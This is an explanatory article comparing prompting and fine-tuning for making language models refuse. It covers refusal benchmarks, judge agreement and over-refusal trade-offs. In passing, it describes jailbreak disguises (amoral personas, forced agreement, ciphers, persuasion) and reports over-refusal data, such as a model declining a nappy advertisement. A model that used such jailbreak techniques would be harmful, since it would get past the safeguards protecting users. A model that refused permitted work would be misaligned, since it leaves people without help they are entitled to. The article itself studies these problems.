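# Prompting and Fine-Tuning Compared as Ways to Make Language Models Refuse

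## What is a behavioural restriction, and how can a model be given one?

A behavioural restriction is a rule about what a language model, the text-generating system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, should not do. Usually, the rule is that the model must decline a certain class of requests. Developers who build products on language models impose these rules in two main ways. They can prompt the model by putting the rule, or examples of it, into the text the model receives with each request. Or they can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, which changes its internal parameters.

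Suppose a telephone company wants a customer-support assistant to answer questions about billing and decline everything else. The assistant should answer "Why was I charged twice in March?" but refuse "Can you write a cover letter for me?" A refusal is a response that declines, wholly or in part, to do what the customer asked. Cover letters are harmless, and a general-purpose model would write one, but the company does not want its billing assistant to do so. The problem is an ordinary one. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of shopping bots that hand out coding advice.

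### Grounds for refusing

The billing assistant may have to decline requests for different reasons. If a customer asks for a neighbour's card number, it should refuse on safety grounds, because complying would hurt someone. It should decline to write the cover letter because the subject is outside its permitted topics. If a customer asks why last month's bill was higher and the assistant has no access to the account, it should say that it cannot tell. The company's restriction does not cover this request, which is harmless and on topic. An evaluator who treats every "I can't help with that" as the same kind of refusal would mark this honest answer as a fault.

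von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sort refusals into 16 categories under the two headings of their title. One "should not" category, which they call chain of command, holds requests that the model declines because the developer's instructions prohibit them. The billing limit belongs there. They left this category out when they prepared data to train their refusal classifiers, partly because few public datasets include developers' instructions and partly because a developer could forbid practically anything. They also found that no set of categories keeps refusals cleanly apart, since a customer can always ask for something that is both forbidden and impossible.

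Model makers expect businesses to set such limits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), Anthropic's statement of how it intends its Claude models to behave, allows a business to confine Claude to the business's core use. For example, if an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should comply even without being given a reason, as a new employee would, and should tell customers who ask that it cannot discuss the subject.

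A working system may need more than one kind of refusal. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public archive. A separate call to a language model first labels each message as on-topic or off-topic, and only on-topic messages are processed further. The assistant is instructed to acknowledge when the documents it has found do not answer the question.

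Inside a model, the grounds for refusal are harder to separate. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, assembled 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might include a request for the phone number of a person who does not exist, which the model should decline for lack of knowledge, and a request for the number of a real but sensitive target, which it should decline for safety. Each was paired with a similar prompt that the model should answer. For each ground, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between the declined prompts and their counterparts, which gives a direction in activation space. Across six models, the two directions had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean they were identical. A classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their counterparts also sorted the knowledge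 cases with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the knowledge cases sorted the safety cases with only 58 to 63% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. These are clear cases, since the researchers kept only the sets on which all six models behaved as intended.

Because of this overlap, training a model to make one kind of refusal may also affect another. Son and colleagues saw something similar when they prepared their own models. The models lost much of their general ability when trained for safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second, but not when trained in the opposite order. The study did not cover limits on subject matter, so how far a billing restriction relies on the same mechanisms is an open question.

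### What the model receives

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, sets out how training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the text in its training data more probable. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of a complete response:

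p(y | c, x; θ) = p(y₁ | c, x; θ) × p(y₂ | c, x, y₁; θ) × …

Here x is the customer's request, y is a response made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, c is whatever other text the developer supplies as context, and θ stands for the weights. Many different responses count as refusals, so the probability that the assistant refuses is a sum over all of them:

P(refuse | c, x; θ) = Σ p(y | c, x; θ), over every y that is a refusal.

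If the total probability of refusing a cover letter request is 0.9, and the system samples responses according to their probabilities, about one in ten customers who ask for a cover letter will get one.

Prompting raises or lowers that number by changing c. Developers usually put the restriction in the system prompt, text placed before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. They can add demonstrations, which are example requests paired with the desired responses. Demonstrations can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, an effect researchers call in-context learning. With a fixed prompt, c is the same for every customer. In retrieval-augmented prompting, a similarity search picks the examples or rules for each request, so c becomes a function of the request and the model computes p(y | c(x), x; θ). Fine-tuning replaces θ with θ + Δ, where Δ is the change that further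 training makes to the weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on requests paired with the right responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

For the request "Can you write a cover letter for me?", the support assistant would work from the following:

| Method | Text supplied with the request | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | "Answer questions about billing. To anything else, reply: I cannot help with that." | θ |
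| Fixed demonstrations | The instruction, then the same few examples for every customer: a double charge explained, a recipe declined | θ |
| Retrieved demonstrations | The instruction, then the stored examples most like this request: help with a CV declined, a letter to a landlord declined | θ |
| Fine-tuning | The instruction alone, or nothing | θ + Δ, after training on many billing questions with answers and many other requests with refusals |

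A customer who asked about the double charge would get the same text in every row except the third, where the search would now bring up examples about charges and refunds.

Yunis and colleagues formalise the developer's aim as finding an update Δ that makes refusals rare on requests the assistant should accept and frequent on those it should reject. The update should also not lower the quality of the answers to accepted requests. A developer who writes a prompt has the same aim but holds Δ at zero and varies c. Yunis and colleagues also kept their system prompt in place, during both training and testing, for every method they tried other than prompting alone. Their fine-tuned models therefore had both a prompt and new weights, so comparing them with prompting alone shows what training adds to an instruction.

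### Two ways to be wrong

An assistant with a restriction can fail by complying with a request that the restriction covers, which is a missed refusal, or by refusing one that it does not cover, which is an over-refusal. Suppose the company tries out an assistant that refuses everything, on 100 billing questions and 100 other requests:

| | Assistant refuses | Assistant complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Restriction covers the request** (cover letter) | Correct refusal: 100 | Missed refusal: 0 |
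| **Restriction does not cover it** (double charge) | Over-refusal: 100 | Correct answer: 0 |

An assistant that refuses every request has a missed-refusal rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, while one that answers every request has the reverse. Either rate is therefore nearly useless on its own, and combining them into one score creates other difficulties.

Some real models come close to each extreme. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts to turn each of a range of models into 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each assistant received 50 questions within its subject and 3,351 factual exam questions outside it. In English, Llama-3.1 8B accepted 99.5% of the on-topic questions but refused only 25.5% of the off-topic ones. Mistral 24B refused 99.9% of the off-topic questions but accepted only 73.1% of the on-topic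 ones. Some large commercial models from 2025 did well on both measures, at least when the off-topic questions were undisguised. GPT-5 accepted 99.1% of on-topic questions and refused 98.4% of off-topic ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 accepted 99.8% and refused 95.1%.

How much each error matters depends on what customers ask, because one rate is a share of billing questions and the other is a share of off-topic requests. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 messages to the telephone company concern billing. With Mistral's rates, the assistant would turn away about 255 customers with billing questions and answer almost none of the 50 off-topic requests. With Llama's rates, it would turn away about 5 and answer about 37 of the off-topic requests. Most support managers would surely prefer Llama's mistakes, but if the 50 off-topic requests were about how to steal card details, the managers would prefer Mistral's.

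The trade-off also appears with the other grounds for refusal. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models decline questions that can't be answered from the supplied documents. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. With safety restrictions, a single alarming word often triggers over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts a question about how to shoot someone with one about where to shoot a good photo. A similar case for the telephone company would be a customer who asks how to kill a subscription.

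### The starting model

All of this depends on the starting model, meaning the model before anyone applies either method. Yunis and colleagues used three models in their main comparison (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), all of which had been through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. Most models in comparisons of this kind have also had safety training. If a system prompt works on such a model, earlier fine-tuning is part of the reason.

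Pretrained or "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, do not provide a clean baseline, because some of them already refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper on the internal basis of refusal, states that base models do not refuse such requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Base LLMs refuse too*. They gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to the chat version of each, and counted responses that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

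Readers of the post questioned whether these were base models in the ordinary sense. The technical report for Qwen2, a later release in the Qwen family, describes pretraining data that included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models, and Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's data. Both models also came out after ChatGPT, when its refusals had already spread across the web. These explanations fit LLaMA 1 less well, because its web data predates ChatGPT and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations its chat version gave.

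A comment in the same discussion reports that Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a documented public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when given a system prompt that described a chat between a curious user and a helpful, polite assistant. The prompt contained no restriction, yet it raised the refusal rate without any change to the model's weights. Many of these refusals were claims not to understand or not to be able, and the comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so Pythia may have been declining everything. Context may also explain part of the disagreement over whether base models refuse. Kissane and colleagues formatted each request as a message to an assistant, whereas the paper that denied such refusals put nothing before the instruction when it examined base models' activations. A base model continues a document, and an assistant in a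 document would quite plausibly decline a harmful request.

The choice of pretraining data also changes the baseline. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that a standard base model completed 44% of unsafe prompts, compared with 11% for one pretrained for safety. On a different test, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cut the rate of unsafe responses from 9.9% to 1.0% by building regular safety reflections into pretraining. Examples in the same paper suggest that over-refusal can also begin at this stage. SafeLM, an earlier safety-pretrained model, declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling this inappropriate, and would not help with an advertisement for nappies.

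How often a model already refuses limits how much prompting or fine-tuning can add. If a chat model already refuses 90% of harmful requests, either method can raise that rate by at most ten percentage points, so a difference between the two can easily be too small to detect. The billing restriction leaves far more room for improvement, because ordinary safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to write a cover letter.

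## How is it decided whether a model has refused?

Missed-refusal and over-refusal rates are calculated from labelled responses, so a judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, must first decide which responses are refusals. "I cannot help with that" is easy to label. A response that declines a request and then fulfils it is harder. For example, the billing assistant might answer the cover letter request with "I can only help with billing, but a good cover letter usually opens by naming the job", followed by three paragraphs of advice.

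### Partial refusals and vague answers

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) would label this reply a partial refusal, which covers any mixture of refusing and complying. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses only two labels. A response is fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology, and everything else is refusal. By this rule the assistant fulfilled the request. A reply that began "Sure, here is your letter" but never produced one would be a refusal, and so would gibberish.

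The rule for counting refusals can change a result a great deal. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe prompts that Röttger and colleagues gave it and partially refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate was 38% if only full refusals count, and 59.6% if partial refusals count too.

Some schemes classify responses differently. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts "I don't know" as a complete refusal, so it does not separate inability from unwillingness. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates explicit from implicit non-compliance, and a vague answer that never openly refuses would fit the implicit category.

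### Phrases, classifiers and large models

The easiest way to detect refusals is to check responses for set phrases. Röttger and colleagues counted any response that opened with "I'm sorry", "as an AI", "I cannot" or a variant as a refusal. This wrongly included GPT-4's answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster, which began by saying sorry about the hamster. The method also missed refusals that were worded differently. For a Mistral 7B model with a safety system prompt, human annotators found full refusals to 87.5% of unsafe prompts and partial refusals to 9%, while phrase matching found refusals to 67% in total.

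Phrase matching works better when researchers fit the list of refusal phrases to each model. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sampled each model's responses to 10,000 prompts to find how it usually words refusals. On samples from two models, the resulting refusal rates differed from a GPT-4 judge's by only 2.4% and 1.2%.

A second option is a small classifier trained on labelled responses, and a third is a large model given written criteria. Xie and colleagues compared all three against 4,400 human labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

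| Judge | Kappa with human labels | Time to judge one model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.37 | about 0 s |
| WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier | 0.61 | 13 s |
| BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.75 | 4 s |
| Mistral 7B, given criteria only | 0.54 | 18 s |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.81 | 11 s |
| GPT-4o, given criteria only | 0.79 | 260 s |

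A classifier's score on one set of responses may not carry over to another. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard reached a kappa of 0.93 on responses to XSTest prompts, and phrase matching reached 0.80. Part of the difference from Xie and colleagues' results probably comes from the responses tested. The 2026 comparison used only responses on which the human annotators agreed, whereas Xie and colleagues included replies to translated and encoded requests, many of them garbled. WildGuard also tended to label requests for clarification and offers of partial help as refusals, while the annotators were divided on them.

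Large models handle varied wording better, but they have trouble with partial refusals too. Human annotators found that Llama 2 partially refused 21.6% of safe prompts, while GPT-4 found 5.6%. Safety training can also interfere with judging. GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of the most harmful Mistral responses. When Xie and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to reason before judging, it declined to give a verdict so often that its kappa fell to −0.51. Still, on the safe prompts, both phrase matching and GPT-4 ranked the five model set-ups in the same order as the human annotators did.

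### What a kappa of 0.6 is worth

Two raters who label almost everything a refusal will agree most of the time even if neither reads the responses. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose a judge and a person each label half of 100 responses as refusals and agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If each labelled 90% as refusals, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same kappa of 0.6 would mean about 7 disagreements instead of 20.

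Kappa stops being informative when the labels are very lopsided. Two raters in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) agreed on whether the text was coherent for 85.2% of responses, yet kappa was 0.24 because nearly all the responses were coherent. They agreed on refusal, where the labels were more balanced, for 90.3% of responses, and kappa was 0.82.

A kappa pooled over several criteria can understate a judge's agreement with humans on refusal and overstate it on the quality of the refusal. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, a study of psychologically informed refusals, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) chose a judge whose kappa with two human annotators was 0.57 and 0.61, pooled over four criteria and 50 answers. On refusal alone the judge reached 0.65 and 0.79, disagreeing with one annotator on two answers and with the other on one. On whether an answer used a recognisable psychological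 strategy, it reached only 0.18 and 0.26, though the annotators' kappa with each other was also only 0.20.

A judge with a kappa of 0.6 on refusal itself can support a claim that one model refuses more than another when the difference is large, but it can't reliably measure how often each model refuses. Suppose it correctly labels 80% of refusals and wrongly labels 20% of compliant answers as refusals, which gives a kappa of 0.6 when half the responses are refusals. If one model refuses 90% of requests and another 70%, the measured rates will be 74% and 62%. The order is right, but both rates are too low and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12. The kappa is also uncertain. With 50 responses, half of them refusals, an observed value of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

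A judge can reliably rank two models by refusal rate only if it makes the same errors on both. It may not do so when prompting is compared with fine-tuning, because a model trained on one fixed refusal sentence will tend to repeat it, while a prompted model may decline in many different ways. If both models refuse 90% of requests, but the judge recognises 95% of the fine-tuned model's refusals and 75% of the prompted model's, the fine-tuned model's measured refusal rate will be 18 percentage points higher. Researchers should therefore check the judge separately on each method's responses.

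Disagreement among human raters also limits how closely a judge can match them. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), people deciding whether responses were unsafe had an average kappa of 0.68 with one another and 0.74 with two language-model judges. A kappa of 0.6 is therefore not far below what people achieve on a question that hard, but it is weak for plain refusal, where human raters often exceed 0.8.

### Three test sets

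A judge needs responses to label, and the requests behind them decide which of the two errors an evaluation can detect.

| Test set | Requests to answer | Requests to refuse | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | By hand, as safe prompts and unsafe contrasts |
| OR-Bench | 80,000, including about 1,000 hard ones | about 600 | Language models wrote and screened the prompts |
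| SORRY-Bench | none | 440, plus 8,800 rewordings | From ten earlier datasets and new requests, balanced over 44 categories |

XSTest's safe prompts only look dangerous. There are 25 of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violent acts in video games. Röttger and colleagues made the unsafe contrast prompts by changing as few words as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both prompts the same way and get one of them wrong.

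Their results for Mistral 7B show why an evaluator needs both safe and unsafe prompts. Without a system prompt, the model fully refused 23.5% of the unsafe prompts. A safety system prompt raised this to 87.5%. It also raised the share of safe prompts that the model fully or partially refused from 1.6% to 18.8%, which a test with only unsafe prompts would have missed.

XSTest is a small set of short English questions, and Cui and colleagues reported that by 2024 Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of the safe ones. They built OR-Bench to be larger and harder. A lightly restricted model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote harmful requests in ten categories and then rewrote each as five borderline but harmless ones. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe. The hard subset contains prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of them, but a high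 refusal rate on this subset is weak evidence of how often a model refuses in ordinary use.

Cui and colleagues estimated that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the screening were actually toxic, or some 1,400 of the 80,000. Models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts, so the hard subset may well contain a larger share of them, and some of its "over-refusals" may be correct refusals.

SORRY-Bench covers refusals more evenly than earlier datasets, which had many requests about fraud and few about self-harm. Xie and colleagues wrote new requests until each category had ten. They also reworded every request in 20 ways, including slang, persuasion, translation and ciphers. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the plain requests and about 90% of those that came with a logical argument for helping. A Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, cut Mistral 7B's fulfilment from 67% to zero.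 Mistral couldn't read the encoded requests, and the benchmark counted its nonsense replies as refusals, so the drop did not reflect greater caution.

SORRY-Bench has no harmless requests, so it cannot detect over-refusal. This matters even for models that don't refuse everything. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing hard but safe ones. A model that scores high on a refusal set may therefore just tend to refuse requests in general.

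### An audit of both errors

A larger comparison came to a different conclusion. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, gave 21 open-weight models the prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest and two other datasets, ToxiGen and BOLD, which concern demographic groups. This produced over 7.1 million responses. Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, labelled each one as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The main results on OR-Bench, from the Llama judge, included these:

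| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Al Hasan and Biswas go too far in concluding that the two errors are effectively independent. The correlation of −0.03 they report depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused fewer harmless prompts tended to give more unsafe answers. The audit also measured something different from Cui and colleagues, because it used all the harmless prompts instead of the hard subset and did not count a safe answer to a toxic prompt as an error. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, since Qwen 2.5 7B kept both errors below 1%.

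The judges agreed closely on over-refusal, with a kappa of 0.847, but their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.356. On Llama 3.1 8B, one judge found a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% and the other 1.12%. Many of their disagreements concerned answers with disclaimers or indirect help. One of the researchers reviewed 50 cases of disagreement and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts are impossible if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, so the review does not settle which judge was better.

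Every published XSTest rate is a whole multiple of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe or 200 unsafe ones. If so, Llama 3 8B's over-refusal rate of 4.22% means it refused 19 of the 250 safe prompts, or 7.6%.

### Ten responses to the same request

The audit took one response per prompt and made each model choose the most probable token at every step. Deployed assistants usually sample, so they can refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Training*, therefore took ten responses to each request and combined them in three ways. Let n be the number of forbidden requests and m the number of responses to each, and let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge labels response j to request i a refusal and 0 if not.

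Mean refusal rate = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

Majority refusal rate = (1/n) × the number of requests i with Σⱼ rᵢⱼ > m/2

Strict refusal rate = (1/n) × the number of requests i with Σⱼ rᵢⱼ = m

Halloran's printed formulas divide by all requests, including harmless ones, so adding harmless requests would lower every rate. Dividing by only the forbidden requests avoids this.

Suppose an assistant has a 97% chance of refusing any forbidden request, and its responses are independent. The chance that all ten responses to a request are refusals is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. With a hundred responses, it falls below 5%. A strict rate, which counts a request as refused only if every response is a refusal, is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports m, the number of responses sampled per request.

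Halloran tested Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO and supplied with retrieved examples, on disguised requests to attack a user's computer. The mean refusal rate was 97%, the majority rate was 99.1%, and the strict rate, which counts only requests refused in all ten responses, was 79.8%. If every request had been equally hard to refuse, the strict rate would have been about 74%. It was higher because some requests were harder to refuse than others. It would have been 97% if all the failures had fallen on the same 3% of requests, but they were spread across many more. About a fifth of the requests got at least one compliant response, and those requests averaged only 1.5 compliant responses out of ten.

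A model's average refusal rate can stay stable while its answers to individual requests change. When Cui and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choices more random, Llama 2 7B's refusal rate on hard prompts fell only from 87.4% to 85.5%. Many requests could still have switched between refusal and compliance. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses ten responses per request but reports the average, so readers can't compare its figures with Halloran's strict rates.

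Strict rates magnify the judge's mistakes as well. If a judge mislabels 2% of refusals at random, a model that refuses every time gets a strict rate of about 82%. Halloran's judge was a small classifier, and a larger model rechecked an attack request only if all ten responses had been labelled compliant. The recheck would therefore miss a single mislabelled refusal among ten. Halloran also chose the judge partly because it labelled every response to the harmless test requests as compliant, so the near-perfect acceptance rates on those requests are weak evidence that the models did not over-refuse.

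The worst case is the right measure when an attacker can keep trying and one success does lasting damage. Halloran's attacks are an example, because a single compliant response could give a stranger access to the victim's computer. In such cases, the number of samples should reflect how many attempts an attacker could plausibly make. The mean is more useful for the billing assistant. If it refuses 97% of requests for cover letters, the company will pay for about three letters in every hundred requests, and it matters little whether a few customers always get one or many occasionally do.

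## How is a restricting prompt written and chosen?

A developer who can count missed refusals and over-refusals can use those counts to choose between prompts. A restricting prompt may contain a bare instruction, general principles, detailed rules, a role for the model, demonstrations, or a mixture of these. The telephone company might start with three versions:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Bare instruction | "Only answer questions about billing. Decline everything else." |
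| Principle and rules | "Customers come here to understand and pay their bills, so help with whatever serves that purpose. Charges, refunds, due dates and roaming fees count as billing. Network faults, new contracts and writing tasks do not. If a message mixes the two, answer the billing part and decline the rest." |
| Role and demonstrations | "You are a courteous billing adviser at a telephone company." Four examples follow: a double charge explained, a cover letter declined, a late fee explained, a recipe declined. |

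The first version is short, but it leaves unclear whether the price of a new contract counts as billing. The rules in the second version settle the cases the developer thought of, and the principle guides the model in the others. The third version suggests the limit through examples without stating it, and the developer has to decide how many examples to include, in what order, and how many should be refusals.

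Adding a single sentence to the prompt can make a model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with and without an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous, toxic or unethical requests. The instruction reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 26.53% to 13.81%, but increased the refusal rate for harmless ones from 11.59% to 19.59%.

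More capable models can show the same trade-off. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) added a system prompt asking models to consider potential harm before responding. All three models tested became safer against attacks that scattered a harmful goal across a long text. However, GPT-5.2's refusal rate on 100 harmless but sensitive questions rose from 2.3% to 13.3%, and the rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 4.7% to 11.7%.

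It is less clear whether rules work better as a list or as a description of how the assistant behaves. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) used a language model to extract principles from 20 pairs of better and worse answers, and presented them either as numbered rules or as a persona-style paragraph. It then compared the answers each prompt produced with those of a model trained with DPO on about 1,000 pairs. Averaged over five datasets, the paragraph beat the DPO model in 69.8% of comparisons and the list in 46.6%. The difference came from three of the datasets, and the two formats were nearly level on the other two, which covered code correctness and technical questions. When the 20 pairs were chosen by a different criterion, the list did better than the paragraph, 58.4% to 51.6%. None of the datasets was about refusals, so these results don't establish that either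 format is better for a restriction, and a developer could reasonably try both.

### Demonstrations added to a system prompt

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University tested whether demonstrations strengthen or weaken a safety prompt. They compared two prompts that told the model to refuse harmful requests. One assigned a role, beginning "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", and the other stated a task, beginning "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses".

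The researchers used each prompt alone, with three harmless questions and their answers, and with three harmful requests and their refusals. The test requests came from four benchmarks: AdvBench (520 requests), HarmBench (300), SG-Bench (1,442) and XSTest (450). They disguised every request in six ways, such as giving the model an amoral persona or forcing it to begin by agreeing. A classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, then labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. The study covered nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, five of which appear in the detailed results for demonstrations. On AdvBench, the share of safe responses changed by these numbers of percentage points:

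| Model | Role prompt + answered questions | Role prompt + refusals | Task prompt + answered questions | Task prompt + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help role prompts and hurt task prompts. They report average changes for answered questions of +2.0 points with the role prompt and −6.6 with the task prompt, but the two averages cover different models. The −6.6 includes all five models, while the role average leaves out the reasoning model, which did worse with demonstrations. The other four models average only +1.4 with the role prompt. The published +2.0 matches the average of the three models that improved, which also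 leaves out Llama 2. Across all five models, the role prompt gained 0.1 points.

AdvBench was also a favourable case. Across all four benchmarks, demonstrations with answered questions lowered the safe rate by 0.6 points with the role prompt and 3.0 with the task prompt, and demonstrations with refusals lowered it by 0.9 and 4.0. With answered questions, the role prompt's small loss came from the reasoning model, and the other four models gained 0.8 points on average. The results therefore support the weaker claim that demonstrations did more damage to this task prompt than to this role prompt. The study tested only one wording of each, so the difference may have little to do with roles and tasks. The wordings also differ in their priorities, since the role prompt puts user safety first and the task prompt begins by asking for helpful answers.

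The study also can't show whether demonstrations increased over-refusal, because its XSTest refusal rates are for models without a safety prompt and combine the safe and unsafe requests.

### Do the proposed explanations work?

Wang and colleagues offer one explanation for each half of their finding. The first treats the model as if it were inferring what kind of assistant it should be. If F is the set of demonstrations, each with a request xᵢ and a response yᵢ, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the assistant is a safe one:

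P(safe | F) / P(unsafe | F) = [P(safe) / P(unsafe)] × Πᵢ [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, safe) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, unsafe)]

A safe assistant is much more likely than an unsafe one to refuse a hacking request, so a refusal raises the odds that the assistant is safe. This should happen under the task prompt too, but there the refusals lowered the safe rate by 8.7 points on average. Both assistants are about equally likely to answer a question about the capital of France, so an answer should barely change the odds. But under the role prompt, answered questions raised the safe rate by up to 4.3 points, nearly as much as the largest gain from refusals, 4.5 points.

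The second explanation is that demonstrations draw attention away from the task prompt. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens as it produces the next one, and the weights add up to 1. If a prompt has length L₀ and the demonstrations have length L_F, and all tokens get similar weights, then the prompt's share is about

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

The same formula applies to the role prompt. Both prompts came first in the input, and the role prompt was slightly shorter, at 22 words against 26. If the demonstrations add 100 words, the role prompt's share falls to 18% and the task prompt's to 21%, so the demonstrations should weaken the role prompt slightly more. Wang and colleagues avoid that conclusion by assuming that a role prompt still works when it loses attention and a task prompt does not, which is most of what they set out to explain.

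The researchers also argue that refusals did more damage than answered questions because they were longer. This difference disappears when the reasoning model is left out. The other four models lost 7.0 points with answered questions and 6.9 with refusals. The researchers didn't measure attention. They also always used three examples, so they couldn't test their prediction that the effects grow as examples are added. They acknowledge that the mechanisms are hypotheses.

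Dai and Patel (2026) found in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* that later demonstrations influenced models more than earlier ones did. They also found that demonstrations of answering harmless requests made some models more likely to comply with harmful requests and other models less likely. The telephone company should therefore test different orders and different proportions of answered and declined requests on the model it plans to use.

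### Three examples in place of fine-tuning

Research on demonstrations began with a more ambitious aim, to turn a base model into an assistant without any training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, token by token. At 77.7% of positions in the fine-tuned model's responses, its token was also the one the base model ranked as most likely. The tokens that differed most were mainly stylistic, including words like "sorry" and "cannot" that introduce refusals. If fine-tuning mostly changes style, a few well-chosen examples might have the same effect.

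The URIAL method places a system prompt and three fixed examples, about 1,000 tokens in total, before every request. One example is about renewable energy, and another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights. In the third, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answer is a gentle refusal that comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something constructive.

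ChatGPT scored the safety of responses to 200 harmful requests from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 with a plain template and 4.29 with URIAL. Five more examples, one of them about safety, raised this to 4.97 but lowered helpfulness from 4.22 to 4.08 and depth from 3.88 to 3.68. The refusal example was not always necessary, since Llama 2 70B scored 4.88 for safety with only the renewable energy example and the system prompt, which said the assistant could refuse controversial questions. Lin and colleagues did not measure how often URIAL caused over-refusal.

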